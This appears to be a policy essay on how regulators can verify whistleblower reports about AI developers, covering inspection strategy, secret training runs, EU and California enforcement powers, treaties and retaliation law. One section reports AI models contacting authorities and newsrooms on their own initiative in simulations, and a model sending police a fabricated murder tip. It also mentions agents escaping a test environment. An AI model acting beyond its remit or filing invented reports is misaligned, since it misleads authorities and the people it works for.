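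Inspections without a report weaken a company's threat to dismiss an employee if inspectors come. Staying silent no longer guarantees that the employee will keep the job, because inspectors may come anyway. The company also risks dismissing a loyal employee over an inspection that no report prompted.

For example, imagine 100 companies, ten of which have been reported. If the regulator inspects only those ten, every inspected company knows that someone reported it. If the regulator also inspects 18 of the other 90 at random, it makes 28 inspections, and an inspected company can infer only a 36% chance that it was reported. The regulator could reduce that to 25% by ignoring four of the ten reports, but it might miss four real breaches. Ignoring reports would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to follow up under the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Extra random inspections cost money but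 avoid both problems.

Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, suggests that random audits might also encourage reporting by making whistleblowers more likely to be heard. Anonymous reporters need the cover of random inspections too, because an employer may still guess who they are.

This approach should suit the leading AI developers fairly well. There are few of them, so a regulator could ask each one for recent safety tests on a regular schedule and include the test a whistleblower mentioned in the next request. If the danger is urgent, though, waiting for the next request may be too slow. Routine checks also cannot protect someone who reports an unlicensed developer unknown to the regulator, because a sudden inspection there probably means that someone reported it.

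### When protection attracts unfounded reports

Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal may lead employees who already expect to be dismissed to report something just to keep their jobs. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment with 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg.

Participants played 30 rounds in groups of four. An employer could break a rule to gain 50 points, but was fined 60 if caught. An employee could ask a prosecutor to investigate, and a fourth player made no decisions but lost points if the employer broke the rule. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had reported, and an investigation always showed whether the employer had broken the rule. At the end of the round, the employer could dismiss the employee. About half the employees were less productive than a replacement,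 so the employer had a reason to dismiss them even if they hadn't reported anything.

The main comparison was between a version without protection and one in which any employee who reported became impossible to dismiss:

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% |
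| Less productive employees who reported when there was none | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported when there was none | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Wrongdoing that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Whistleblower protection led employees to report more of the real wrongdoing. But prosecutors investigated fewer of the reports, so detection did not improve, and employers did not behave any better.

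The prosecutors' reluctance made some financial sense. They lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer, 20 for ignoring a guilty one and 10 for investigating a guilty one, so investigating was worthwhile only if a report had at least a two-thirds chance of being true. The likelihood that a report was true was above that threshold without whistleblower protection and below it with protection.

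Money doesn't fully explain how often prosecutors investigated. In one variant, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed wrongdoing, which removed the incentive to make things up, and 76% of reports were true. Prosecutors investigated 79% of them, the same share as in a similar variant where any investigated report brought protection and only 54% of reports were true. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may undervalue reports when the reporter has protection.

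*Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier draft of the 2020 paper, put more of the blame on fraudulent claims and found that stricter, "fact-based" protection reduced the problem. But requiring whistleblowers to be proved right before they get any protection would be a mistake. The 2020 version points out that the truth came out immediately in the laboratory, while a real whistleblower may wait years for a court to confirm it.

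There are other reasons not to apply the percentages to AI. Employees in the experiment could send only a yes-or-no signal, whereas an engineer can attach a test log. False reports also had no lasting consequences in the experiment, and Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer of them in real workplaces, where they can damage a career.

The consequences of a mistake are different too. Suppose ignoring a true report about a dangerous model does 100 times as much damage as a wasted check. A check is then worthwhile if the report has even a 1% chance of being true. The 19% chance in the earlier example is far above that. Officials should therefore be much more willing to check such reports than the prosecutors were. They should also judge an engineer's test results the same way whether or not the engineer is about to be dismissed.

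### Competitors, liars and honest mistakes

Competitors have a reason to exaggerate. Just before a rival's launch, a developer might accuse the rival of skipping safety tests, hoping an investigation will delay the launch or frighten customers. Even an accurate complaint can mislead if it leaves out a later test that the rival passed. There is little evidence on how often this happens in AI.

Rejecting competitors' complaints would still be a mistake, since competitors understand the technology and have good reason to study a rival's products closely. The regulator can give less weight to unsupported claims and check any that it can reproduce. If a competitor complains that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, officials can ask the chatbot the same questions. If the complaint concerns an internal test, they can ask the accused company for the record without announcing an investigation. Officials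 also benefit from knowing who is complaining, which is one advantage of the signed forms the European Commission uses for companies.

Many legal systems punish people who knowingly make false reports. Article 23 of the Whistleblower Directive requires EU member states to penalise whistleblowers who knowingly report false information and to provide for compensation for the resulting damage. In the United States, knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Article 85 of the AI Act contains no penalty for false complaints, so a company harmed by a malicious one would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on defamation or unfair competition.

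These penalties depend on what the reporter knew, and an investigation that finds no breach does not establish that. Article 243 of China's Criminal Law punishes people who invent facts to get someone prosecuted, but explicitly exempts those who accuse someone by mistake.

People who report in good faith but turn out to be wrong need protection, because insiders usually see only part of what happened. For example, an engineer might see a model fail a test of whether it will help with biological weapons, hear nothing more, and then learn that the release is going ahead. Another team may have fixed the problem without telling anyone. The engineer can't safely find out, but the regulator can ask for the record. If being wrong meant a fine or dismissal, an engineer who was 70% sure would probably keep quiet, even though a regulator would very much want that report.

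Mechtenberg and colleagues note that most existing laws generally require whistleblowers to have only a reasonable belief in what they report, and that sanctions for claims that later prove unfounded are usually mild or absent. They also cite a comparison of 23 countries in which protection often continued even after it turned out that there had been no wrongdoing. Some weak claims will therefore get through. The US Department of Labor's safety agency dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but those cases concerned alleged retaliation, and a case can fail for lack of evidence even if the person who brought it was honest.

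### Complaints written with AI

AI has made complaints much easier to write. The best figures come from the European Ombudsman, who would handle complaints about the AI Office. The Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,490 complaints, up from 2,264 the previous year, according to an announcement by the European Ombudsman (2026). Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) reported this 54% rise and a possible link to AI tools.

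The Ombudsman attributes the 54% rise in complaints partly to people learning about the office from AI tools. In its annual report, the office mentions AI-assisted writing in connection with a smaller group, the 2,249 complaints outside its mandate. Those rose by 62%, apparently in part because people used AI to help write them. The office doesn't say how many complaints involved AI or how it could tell.

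Some of the extra complaints were useful. The number of inquiries rose from 415 to 492, and the Ombudsman welcomes the greater public awareness. But complaints grew faster, so inquiries fell from about 18 to 14 per 100 complaints. Inadmissible complaints, often from people who had not first contacted the institution concerned, rose by 86%. The Ombudsman links this rise to inaccurate advice from AI, which sometimes named an institution that had nothing to do with the problem.

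In October 2025 the office stopped registering complaints sent by email and began replying with a standard message that directs people to its online form. This seems to have helped. About 67% of the complaints it received that year through October were outside its mandate, compared with 47% in November and December. Part of that drop may have occurred only because emails no longer counted as complaints, and some people with a good case may have given up when they saw the form.

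A regulator of AI companies should expect similar complaints. Good writing will be a less reliable sign that a complaint is serious, because anyone can now use AI to produce three pages that cite the right articles of the AI Act. Officials can ask for details that the writer could only know from experience, such as which product they used, when they used it and what it did. Rejecting a complaint because AI helped to write it would be unfair to people who write badly or don't speak the language well. Regulators can also use AI to handle complaints. The European Ombudsman's staff may use it to summarise large documents attached to complaints, according to the Ombudsman's *Artificial intelligence*.

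### Reports sent by AI

AI models have also tried to report wrongdoing on their own initiative, mostly in simulations. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 found evidence of faked clinical trials at a fictional drug company and notified the US Food and Drug Administration, the SEC and a newsroom, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. In later tests by Anthropic, models from several developers sometimes tried to report conduct that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They did so more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found signs of fraud on its user's laptop and warned a lawyer and investors, but did not contact any authority. Under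 OpenAI's rules, its models should refuse to help in such cases and should not try to enforce the law.

In October 2026 it emerged that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder (AFP, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026)). The police called the behaviour unacceptable, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. More such reports may follow, since a new hotline encourages AI agents to report one another (Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026)).

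A regulator could treat a report from an AI like an anonymous tip, which may lead to evidence but proves nothing by itself. Officials should try to find the person or company running the agent and obtain the original documents. They should be careful about treating matching reports as corroboration, because 100 copies of one model that read the same misleading email may all make the same mistake. The law is also unsettled, and Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether the Whistleblower Directive protects a person who sets up an AI system to report wrongdoing, and who is liable if the system wrongly discloses something. Acknowledging a report could alert the accused company, because an agent working for that company may have sent the report from a company email account.

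## Checking a report of unlicensed or unsafe AI work

A report gives officials a reason to look, and the allegation determines what evidence they need and who is likely to have it.

| Allegation | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Service offered without a permit or filing | Official register; number shown on the product; launch date; name of the underlying model | Regulator, app stores, users, the model's owner |
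| Large training run that the developer did not notify | Training logs; dated plans; chip purchases or cloud bills; electricity use; staff testimony | Developer, chip sellers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers, engineers and data-centre staff |
| Safety failure that the developer concealed | Original evaluation results; messages about them; published safety report; staff testimony | Developer, outside evaluators, regulator, safety staff |

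### A missing permit or filing

A register shows only whether an entry exists. Officials still have to establish that the service needed an entry and that the accused company provides the service. If someone reported an unfiled companion chatbot in China, officials would search for both the company's legal name and the app's brand, find out which model the app uses, and ask that model's owner whether the app is a customer. App store records or a user's payment receipt can show when the service opened to the public.

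*Article 83* of the EU AI Act covers similar paperwork failures for high-risk systems, including missing technical documentation or no entry in the EU database. If the provider doesn't fix them, the national authority must restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Officials don't have to show that the system is dangerous, so these failures should be among the easier breaches to prove once the postponed high-risk rules apply.

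According to METR, from 1 January 2027 a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with Illinois to operate a frontier model there. Officials will be able to check a report of a missing statement in their own files. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

### How big a secret training run would be

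To check whether a run passed the EU's threshold for notification, 10^25 FLOPs, or California's threshold of 10^26, officials can start with a rule of thumb:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOPs.

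The number of operations can be used to estimate the number of chips. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOPs per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second if training uses 40% of that speed. That is about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 megawatts.

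The run would also leave a large bill. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 32,000 would cost around $1 billion. Renting them for 90 days would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, a price used in one of the estimates in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

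Officials can use these calculations to test a report before they contact anyone. For example, an insider might describe the same model but say it trained on 5,000 chips for 90 days, when those chips could have done only about a sixth of the work in that time. The insider may know about only one of several sites, or have the wrong model size.

An honest insider could also misjudge whether a model crosses the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion per token, the same training takes about 5 × 10^24 FLOPs, half the EU threshold. Under SB 53, the total also includes compute from later fine-tuning and other modifications.

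The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when it reaches the threshold or learns that it will. At a steady pace, the 90-day run would pass 10^25 FLOPs on day nine, making day 23 the last possible deadline. The real deadline was probably earlier, because the developer must have known roughly how big the run would be when it reserved the chips. A dated budget could therefore be better proof of a late notification than the training log.

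The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that developers must submit a notification when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This counts against a developer who argues that the Act doesn't yet cover a model in research. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk without a notification, so it can act on the risk before settling who should have notified it of what.

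### What officials could check from outside

Suppose an engineer says that a developer trained the trillion-parameter model at a named site between March and May. From outside, officials could look for:

- a building of the right size in satellite images
- a grid connection that can carry 45 megawatts
- a rise in electricity use in March
- purchases or rentals of about 32,000 chips

They might need a legal order to get the electricity and sales records. Even with all four, they couldn't see the number of parameters or tokens, or tell one long run from several shorter ones. According to Baker and colleagues, power use may help distinguish training a model from running it for customers, but the method is too coarse to check rules about particular kinds of training.

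Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. These are rough judgements and assume help from intelligence agencies, which an AI regulator may not have. Still, a new site with 32,000 chips should be hard to hide from a government that is looking for it.

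An established developer could hide the run more easily than a newcomer. If it already has a data centre drawing several hundred megawatts, it needs no new building, and its power use may hardly change because the chips were already busy. Fewer people would know, too. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, suppliers, and finance and procurement staff among the possible witnesses to a secret data centre. The witnesses to secret work in a known data centre would mainly be researchers, managers and the people who run the computers.

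To check a known site, officials would need the company's records. A site drawing 45 megawatts uses about 97 gigawatt-hours over 90 days, and the company should be able to say what work it used that electricity for. Baker and colleagues suggest treating an implausible answer as a warning sign, for example if a major AI company claims it used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations.

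Inspectors could also check a training log by repeating part of the run. They would start from a saved copy of the model and see whether training on the recorded data produced the next saved copy. Repeating 1% of the example run would take 1,000 chips 29 days. Baker and colleagues say that such methods still have unsolved technical problems.

### How splitting and efficiency weaken the check

The developer can make the run less conspicuous without reducing the number of operations:

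| Method | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One site for 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| One site for 360 days | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| Ten sites for 90 days | 3,200 at each | 4.5 MW at each |
| One site for 90 days, with faster arithmetic and 50% use | 13,000 | 18 MW |

The last row assumes the H100s calculate with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed. Scher and colleagues use the same settings in their own estimates and call them realistic but optimistic. With those settings, a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would need only about 1,300 chips for 90 days. They are unsure whether anyone would find a site of about that size.

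Splitting a run across several sites makes the buildings harder to spot but does less to hide the spending. Ten sites together still need 32,000 chips, so sales records and cloud bills may reveal a run that satellite images miss. The developer could buy through several companies, but then more people would have to keep quiet. Slow connections between sites can also waste computing time and make the run longer or more expensive.

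If a developer finds a better training method that gets the same abilities from a tenth of the operations, the example run falls to 10^25 FLOPs and no longer reaches California's threshold. An insider who correctly believes the model is dangerous could therefore be mistaken in thinking that the developer broke a rule based on computing power.

### A concealed safety failure

To prove concealment, officials have to show that a test failed, that someone responsible knew, and that the company made a false statement or withheld a result it had to disclose. An engineer's log can prove the failure if it identifies the model version and the safeguards in use. Messages or minutes of the release decision can show who knew.

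The regulator may already have the statement to compare with the log. According to METR, developers that signed the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office a safety and security report before releasing one of the most advanced models. The report must justify accepting the remaining risks. The Office can therefore look for contradictions between the report and the log without telling the company that anyone has complained.

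Officials can also try to reproduce the failure in the public product, but they may need many attempts. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that 20 independent attempts will all miss it. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 60 attempts. Even then, the attempts may fail because the company has fixed the flaw since the engineer saw it, and a successful reproduction doesn't show that anyone at the company knew about the flaw.

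Outside evaluators are useful witnesses because they may have results that the developer can't delete. The EU's code calls for developers to engage independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless the models are similar to ones already considered safe. From 2028, Illinois's audits will create another record. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, and state officials may ask to see it. Because the audits cover only procedures, the report may show that a test took place but not whether the model is safe.

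### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has three main powers over general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence from documents to evaluations to corrective measures.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials can demand the documentation that a developer must keep and any other information they need to assess whether it has obeyed the Act. For a secret training run, that could include training logs, chip reservations and cloud bills. The demand goes to the developer, and Articles 91 to 93 give no express power to get records from a cloud company or electricity supplier, search an office or question employees. If the developer hands over a false log, the Office may need a whistleblower to discover it.

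The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to assess compliance when the documents are insufficient. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under rules the Commission adopted in July 2026, officials may ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for any access that employees have.

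The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that tracks what officials do with the model. This could help protect a whistleblower, because a company that watched the tests might work out what somebody had reported.

Officials would still want to know that they had the same model as the public. They could ask both versions the same questions, but one different answer would prove little, because models often choose words partly at random and small rounding differences can change the answer. Baker and colleagues explain how to remove these variations, for instance by fixing the random settings and processing the same questions together.

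The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises and make them binding. The clause on compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" before it can order a safety fix. The listed measures mostly concern models on the market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could stop a training run before release.

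Under Article 101, a developer that refuses a demand for documents or access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for breaching the main duties. Setting the same maximum is sensible, since a lower fine for refusing would give a guilty company a reason to hide the evidence. Christoph puts the maximum for refusing at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but that limit comes from a different article, on misleading national authorities.

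### The powers of national authorities and California

National authorities can get full access to a high-risk AI system's documentation and to the data its provider used for training and testing, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess the system and other checks have proved insufficient. EU product law also allows unannounced inspections, and the European Commission's *Article 74* says authorities can use some of their powers remotely.

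These authorities sometimes need information that only the developer of the underlying model has. The European Commission's *Article 75* requires the AI Office to enforce access to that information on a reasoned request and pass on what is relevant within 30 days. A national authority can also ask the Office to investigate an AI system that only the Office supervises, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Someone who has complained to the Office and heard nothing may therefore do better to persuade a national authority to ask. This route covers AI systems, so it wouldn't help with a secret training run.

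California can't examine a model in the same way, because SB 53 gives the state no express power to demand weights or run its own tests. The state relies on what developers publish or submit, and on the Attorney General's ability to sue. The Attorney General can subpoena documents and witnesses under general state law, as the office did with OpenAI, and can also subpoena other companies. California may therefore be better able than the Commission to trace a secret training run through a cloud company, but less able to find out whether the resulting model is dangerous.

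Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, in which companies disclose evidence about their own risk management and public bodies check it. They say California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. That seems right, because a subpoena can produce a large volume of test results that someone at the office has to understand.

### Too few experts, foreign developers and internal models

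The AI Office has a similar shortage. Christoph calls it significantly under-resourced and says its unit for the riskiest models is small. He cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, and must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This check guards against bias but may count against some of the best candidates, because many people learn to test models by doing so for developers. Regulators also compete with developers for staff. Among the contributors to the report by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

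The Commission can act against foreign developers that sell in the EU. It can send demands to their European representative, fine them, or keep a model off the market. These measures pose little threat to a laboratory with no European customers or assets. In that case, the Commission would need help from the laboratory's own government, which may be paying for the work.

A model that a company uses only internally is hard to check because outsiders have no product to test, and it may fall outside the AI Act. According to the Act's preamble, a model is not on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes, it isn't essential to a product or service for others, and it doesn't affect people's rights. An insider reporting such a model to the AI Office should explain any connection with a product.

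California's law is more useful for checking a report. According to METR, large developers normally have to send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If an engineer's evidence contradicts a summary, the state can investigate a specific statement rather than a general fear about a secret model.

### Whistleblowers in plans for international agreements

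Checking compliance with an international AI agreement is harder, because a government may be helping to hide the work. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the research organisation RAND, propose six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI. Three use technology: security features in chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

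The technical methods need more research, but whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates these programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. However, Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

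The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, but a government could choose a smaller and more loyal group, and AI may reduce the number of engineers that a project needs.

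Whistleblowers may be most valuable where physical checks are weakest. Splitting a training run across many small sites makes it harder to find from the air, but usually requires more people to build and operate the sites. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programmes could therefore still work when training is widely dispersed.

They also consider how employees could report while their own government is watching them. Each country would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the other side had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit wouldn't give a whistleblower away. Staff could read the parts of their employer's declaration that cover their own work and say privately whether those parts were true. An engineer could notice that the declaration listed a cluster as idle in a month when it was busy, even without knowing about a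 secret project.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed protection. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, so the draft's limits are strict. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOPs, a hundredth of the example run, and requires clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be in declared facilities.

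Article X of the draft protects people who give credible information in good faith, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. It covers officials, suppliers and researchers as well as employees. Countries would have to:

- prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment and visa cancellation
- treat contract terms that forbid such reports as void
- provide secure channels that allow anonymous reports
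- offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with safe travel

Mistreating a whistleblower would itself breach the agreement. Scher and colleagues included these protections partly because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has none, so an informant depends on domestic law. Asylum helps only informants who can leave their country. The clauses would also be hard to enforce, because a government that imprisons an engineer can give another reason, and other countries may never learn that the engineer tried to report anything.

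A credible report could lead to a "challenge inspection", in which inspectors get access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year. The draft requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

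If inspectors still find only suggestive evidence, Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification, then investigating the site or staff more closely and, if necessary, using more intrusive methods. In an extreme case, the other side could demand that the country switch off the computers during the investigation. A two-week pause for the 32,000 chips in the example would cost about $22 million in lost computing time, at $2 per chip-hour.

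## Legal protection against retaliation

No treaty yet offers AI whistleblowers asylum or safe travel, so an engineer who reports a secret training run depends on the employment law where they work. Even if they are right about the danger, they can lose a retaliation case because they reported it to the wrong body, were a contractor rather than an employee, or reported conduct that was legal.

A protected disclosure is a report that meets the legal conditions for protection. These conditions differ a good deal between the EU's Whistleblower Directive, California's SB 53, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act proposed in the US Senate, and British law, which applies the same conditions to AI as to any other industry.

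| | EU Directive | California's SB 53 | US Senate bill | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone who learned of a breach through work | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees under general state law | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, agency staff and some contractors |
| Subject of report | Breach of EU law in listed areas | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or breach of SB 53 | Breach of federal law, failure to respond to a serious danger, or security lapse | Crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to anyone's health or safety, or a cover-up, among others |
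| Belief | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest |
| Recipient | Employer, national authority or EU body; the public in limited cases | Attorney General, federal authority, supervisor or authorised colleague | Regulator, police, Congress, supervisor or authorised colleague | Employer or listed regulator; others on stricter conditions |
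| Proof | Employer must justify its action | Employee shows that the report contributed; employer must then show it would have acted anyway | Same as SB 53 | Employer must usually show its reason |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, interim relief and compensation under national law | Court order and legal fees; lawyers disagree about damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and fees | Compensation without a cap; reinstatement possible |

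### Which of these rules are in force

The Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but an employee normally can't sue a private employer under a directive and must rely on the national law that implements it. According to Koivula and Koch, every member state had such a law by July 2025. The Commission had not confirmed that all of these laws met the Directive's standards, and its 2024 review found weaknesses in several countries' laws, including in their protection against retaliation. In March 2025 the Court of Justice ordered five countries to pay penalties for implementing the Directive late, including €34 million for Germany.

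Koivula and Koch also expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. The delay matters most where a national law lists the EU rules it covers, because an employer could argue that the law doesn't protect reports about a rule missing from the list. Whistleblowers are safer if they also allege a breach of product safety or data protection law, because the Directive covered those subjects from the start.

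SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the Senate bill has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment does not appear to have become law. The original bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

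The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan bill that was still a draft in August, also has whistleblower clauses. Sayidali and colleagues support all three proposals but praise this one only "to an extent". Private-sector AI workers in the United States currently have no federal whistleblower law written specifically for them. Bloomberg Government notes that those at publicly traded companies may be able to use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only if they report fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules.

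### Whom the laws protect

The Directive protects the widest range of people. It covers anyone with almost any professional link to the company, as well as a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. It also protects individuals who help a whistleblower but, as Koivula and Koch point out, not support organisations. EU law must govern the working relationship, so an engineer in San Francisco has a claim under an EU contract but not under an American one.

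SB 53 doesn't protect a whistleblower's relatives from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this is a real deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in the AI industry. If a developer employs both, it could punish one for the other's report.

SB 53's special protection covers only employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law's definition, published on FindLaw, doesn't make clear how many people that includes. For this purpose, a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights that causes only financial loss, although developers don't have to report such a theft to the state. An employee who guards the servers could therefore argue that they are covered. On a narrow reading, only part of the safety team would qualify. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees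 whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

The clearest gap in protection is for contractors, whom developers often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who works full-time for one developer could argue in court that they are an employee. California law supports this argument, because it generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. A contractor who tests models for several developers would have a weaker case.

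The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* has expressly included independent contractors since Grassley introduced it, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence-bill amendment with adding them. It is less clear whether the bill covers staff of an outside evaluation company, because they work for the evaluator and not for the developer. Ganz and Koch recommend naming such organisations and their employees in the law. They also recommend that it protect "persons" instead of "individuals", so that an evaluator that loses a contract for reporting a danger could bring a claim itself.

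British law covers agency staff and some contractors but not the genuinely self-employed. An evaluator's employee could sue the evaluator for retaliation but would usually have no claim against the developer.

### The late changes to SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed the bill, amendments limited protection to employees responsible for critical safety risks, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended in June that the law protect contractors and third parties too.

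Groups that had supported the early draft objected to the narrower scope. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in technology companies, called it "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough to report.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that SB 53 was a bold step because it protects people who report a dangerous practice even if the practice is legal. He told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. AI companies had worried about exposing trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said that if too many people had protection, a very large number might use it unfairly.

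In the laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protection led many employees to report wrongdoing that hadn't happened, especially those who already expected to lose their jobs. But limiting protection to certain jobs is a poor way to prevent this, because a safety team member who expects to be dismissed has the same incentive to report falsely as anyone else. The concern about trade secrets is also weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and certain colleagues, and gives nobody a right to send secrets to a newspaper or a competitor.

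Qualifying employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, because the law defines that risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". They need only reasonable cause to believe there is such a danger, not proof that the catastrophe would happen. Critics overstate the limits on this protection. The Public Press reported that, outside the catastrophic scenario, employees are protected only after a safety problem has caused death or injury, but that requirement comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines whose job qualifies.

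The critics also give little weight to the protection that other employees keep under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. Any employee can still report a breach of the law, including a developer's breach of the new duties SB 53 created.

### A broken law or a serious danger

The central dispute in this field is whether whistleblowers should have to point to a broken law to be protected. Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to argue that they shouldn't. If an OpenAI employee had noticed beforehand that agents could escape from the test environment and had warned a government body, the employee might not have been able to name a law that the test would break. It is unclear whether any American law would have protected them. Current and former employees of AI companies made the same complaint about ordinary whistleblower law in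 a 2024 open letter on AI risk.

There are decent arguments for protecting only reports of lawbreaking. The law gives everyone a fixed standard, while "danger" may describe an ordinary disagreement between colleagues about how much testing is enough. A violation also gives the regulator grounds to act. The Institute for Law & AI observes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer hasn't broken the law, so a protected warning might not lead to any action.

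I find the case for covering danger stronger on balance—

a warning can prompt officials to ask questions, or lawmakers to close a gap, even when nobody has broken a rule yet.

SB 53 is a compromise. It protects safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger", but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. That means a risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

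- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

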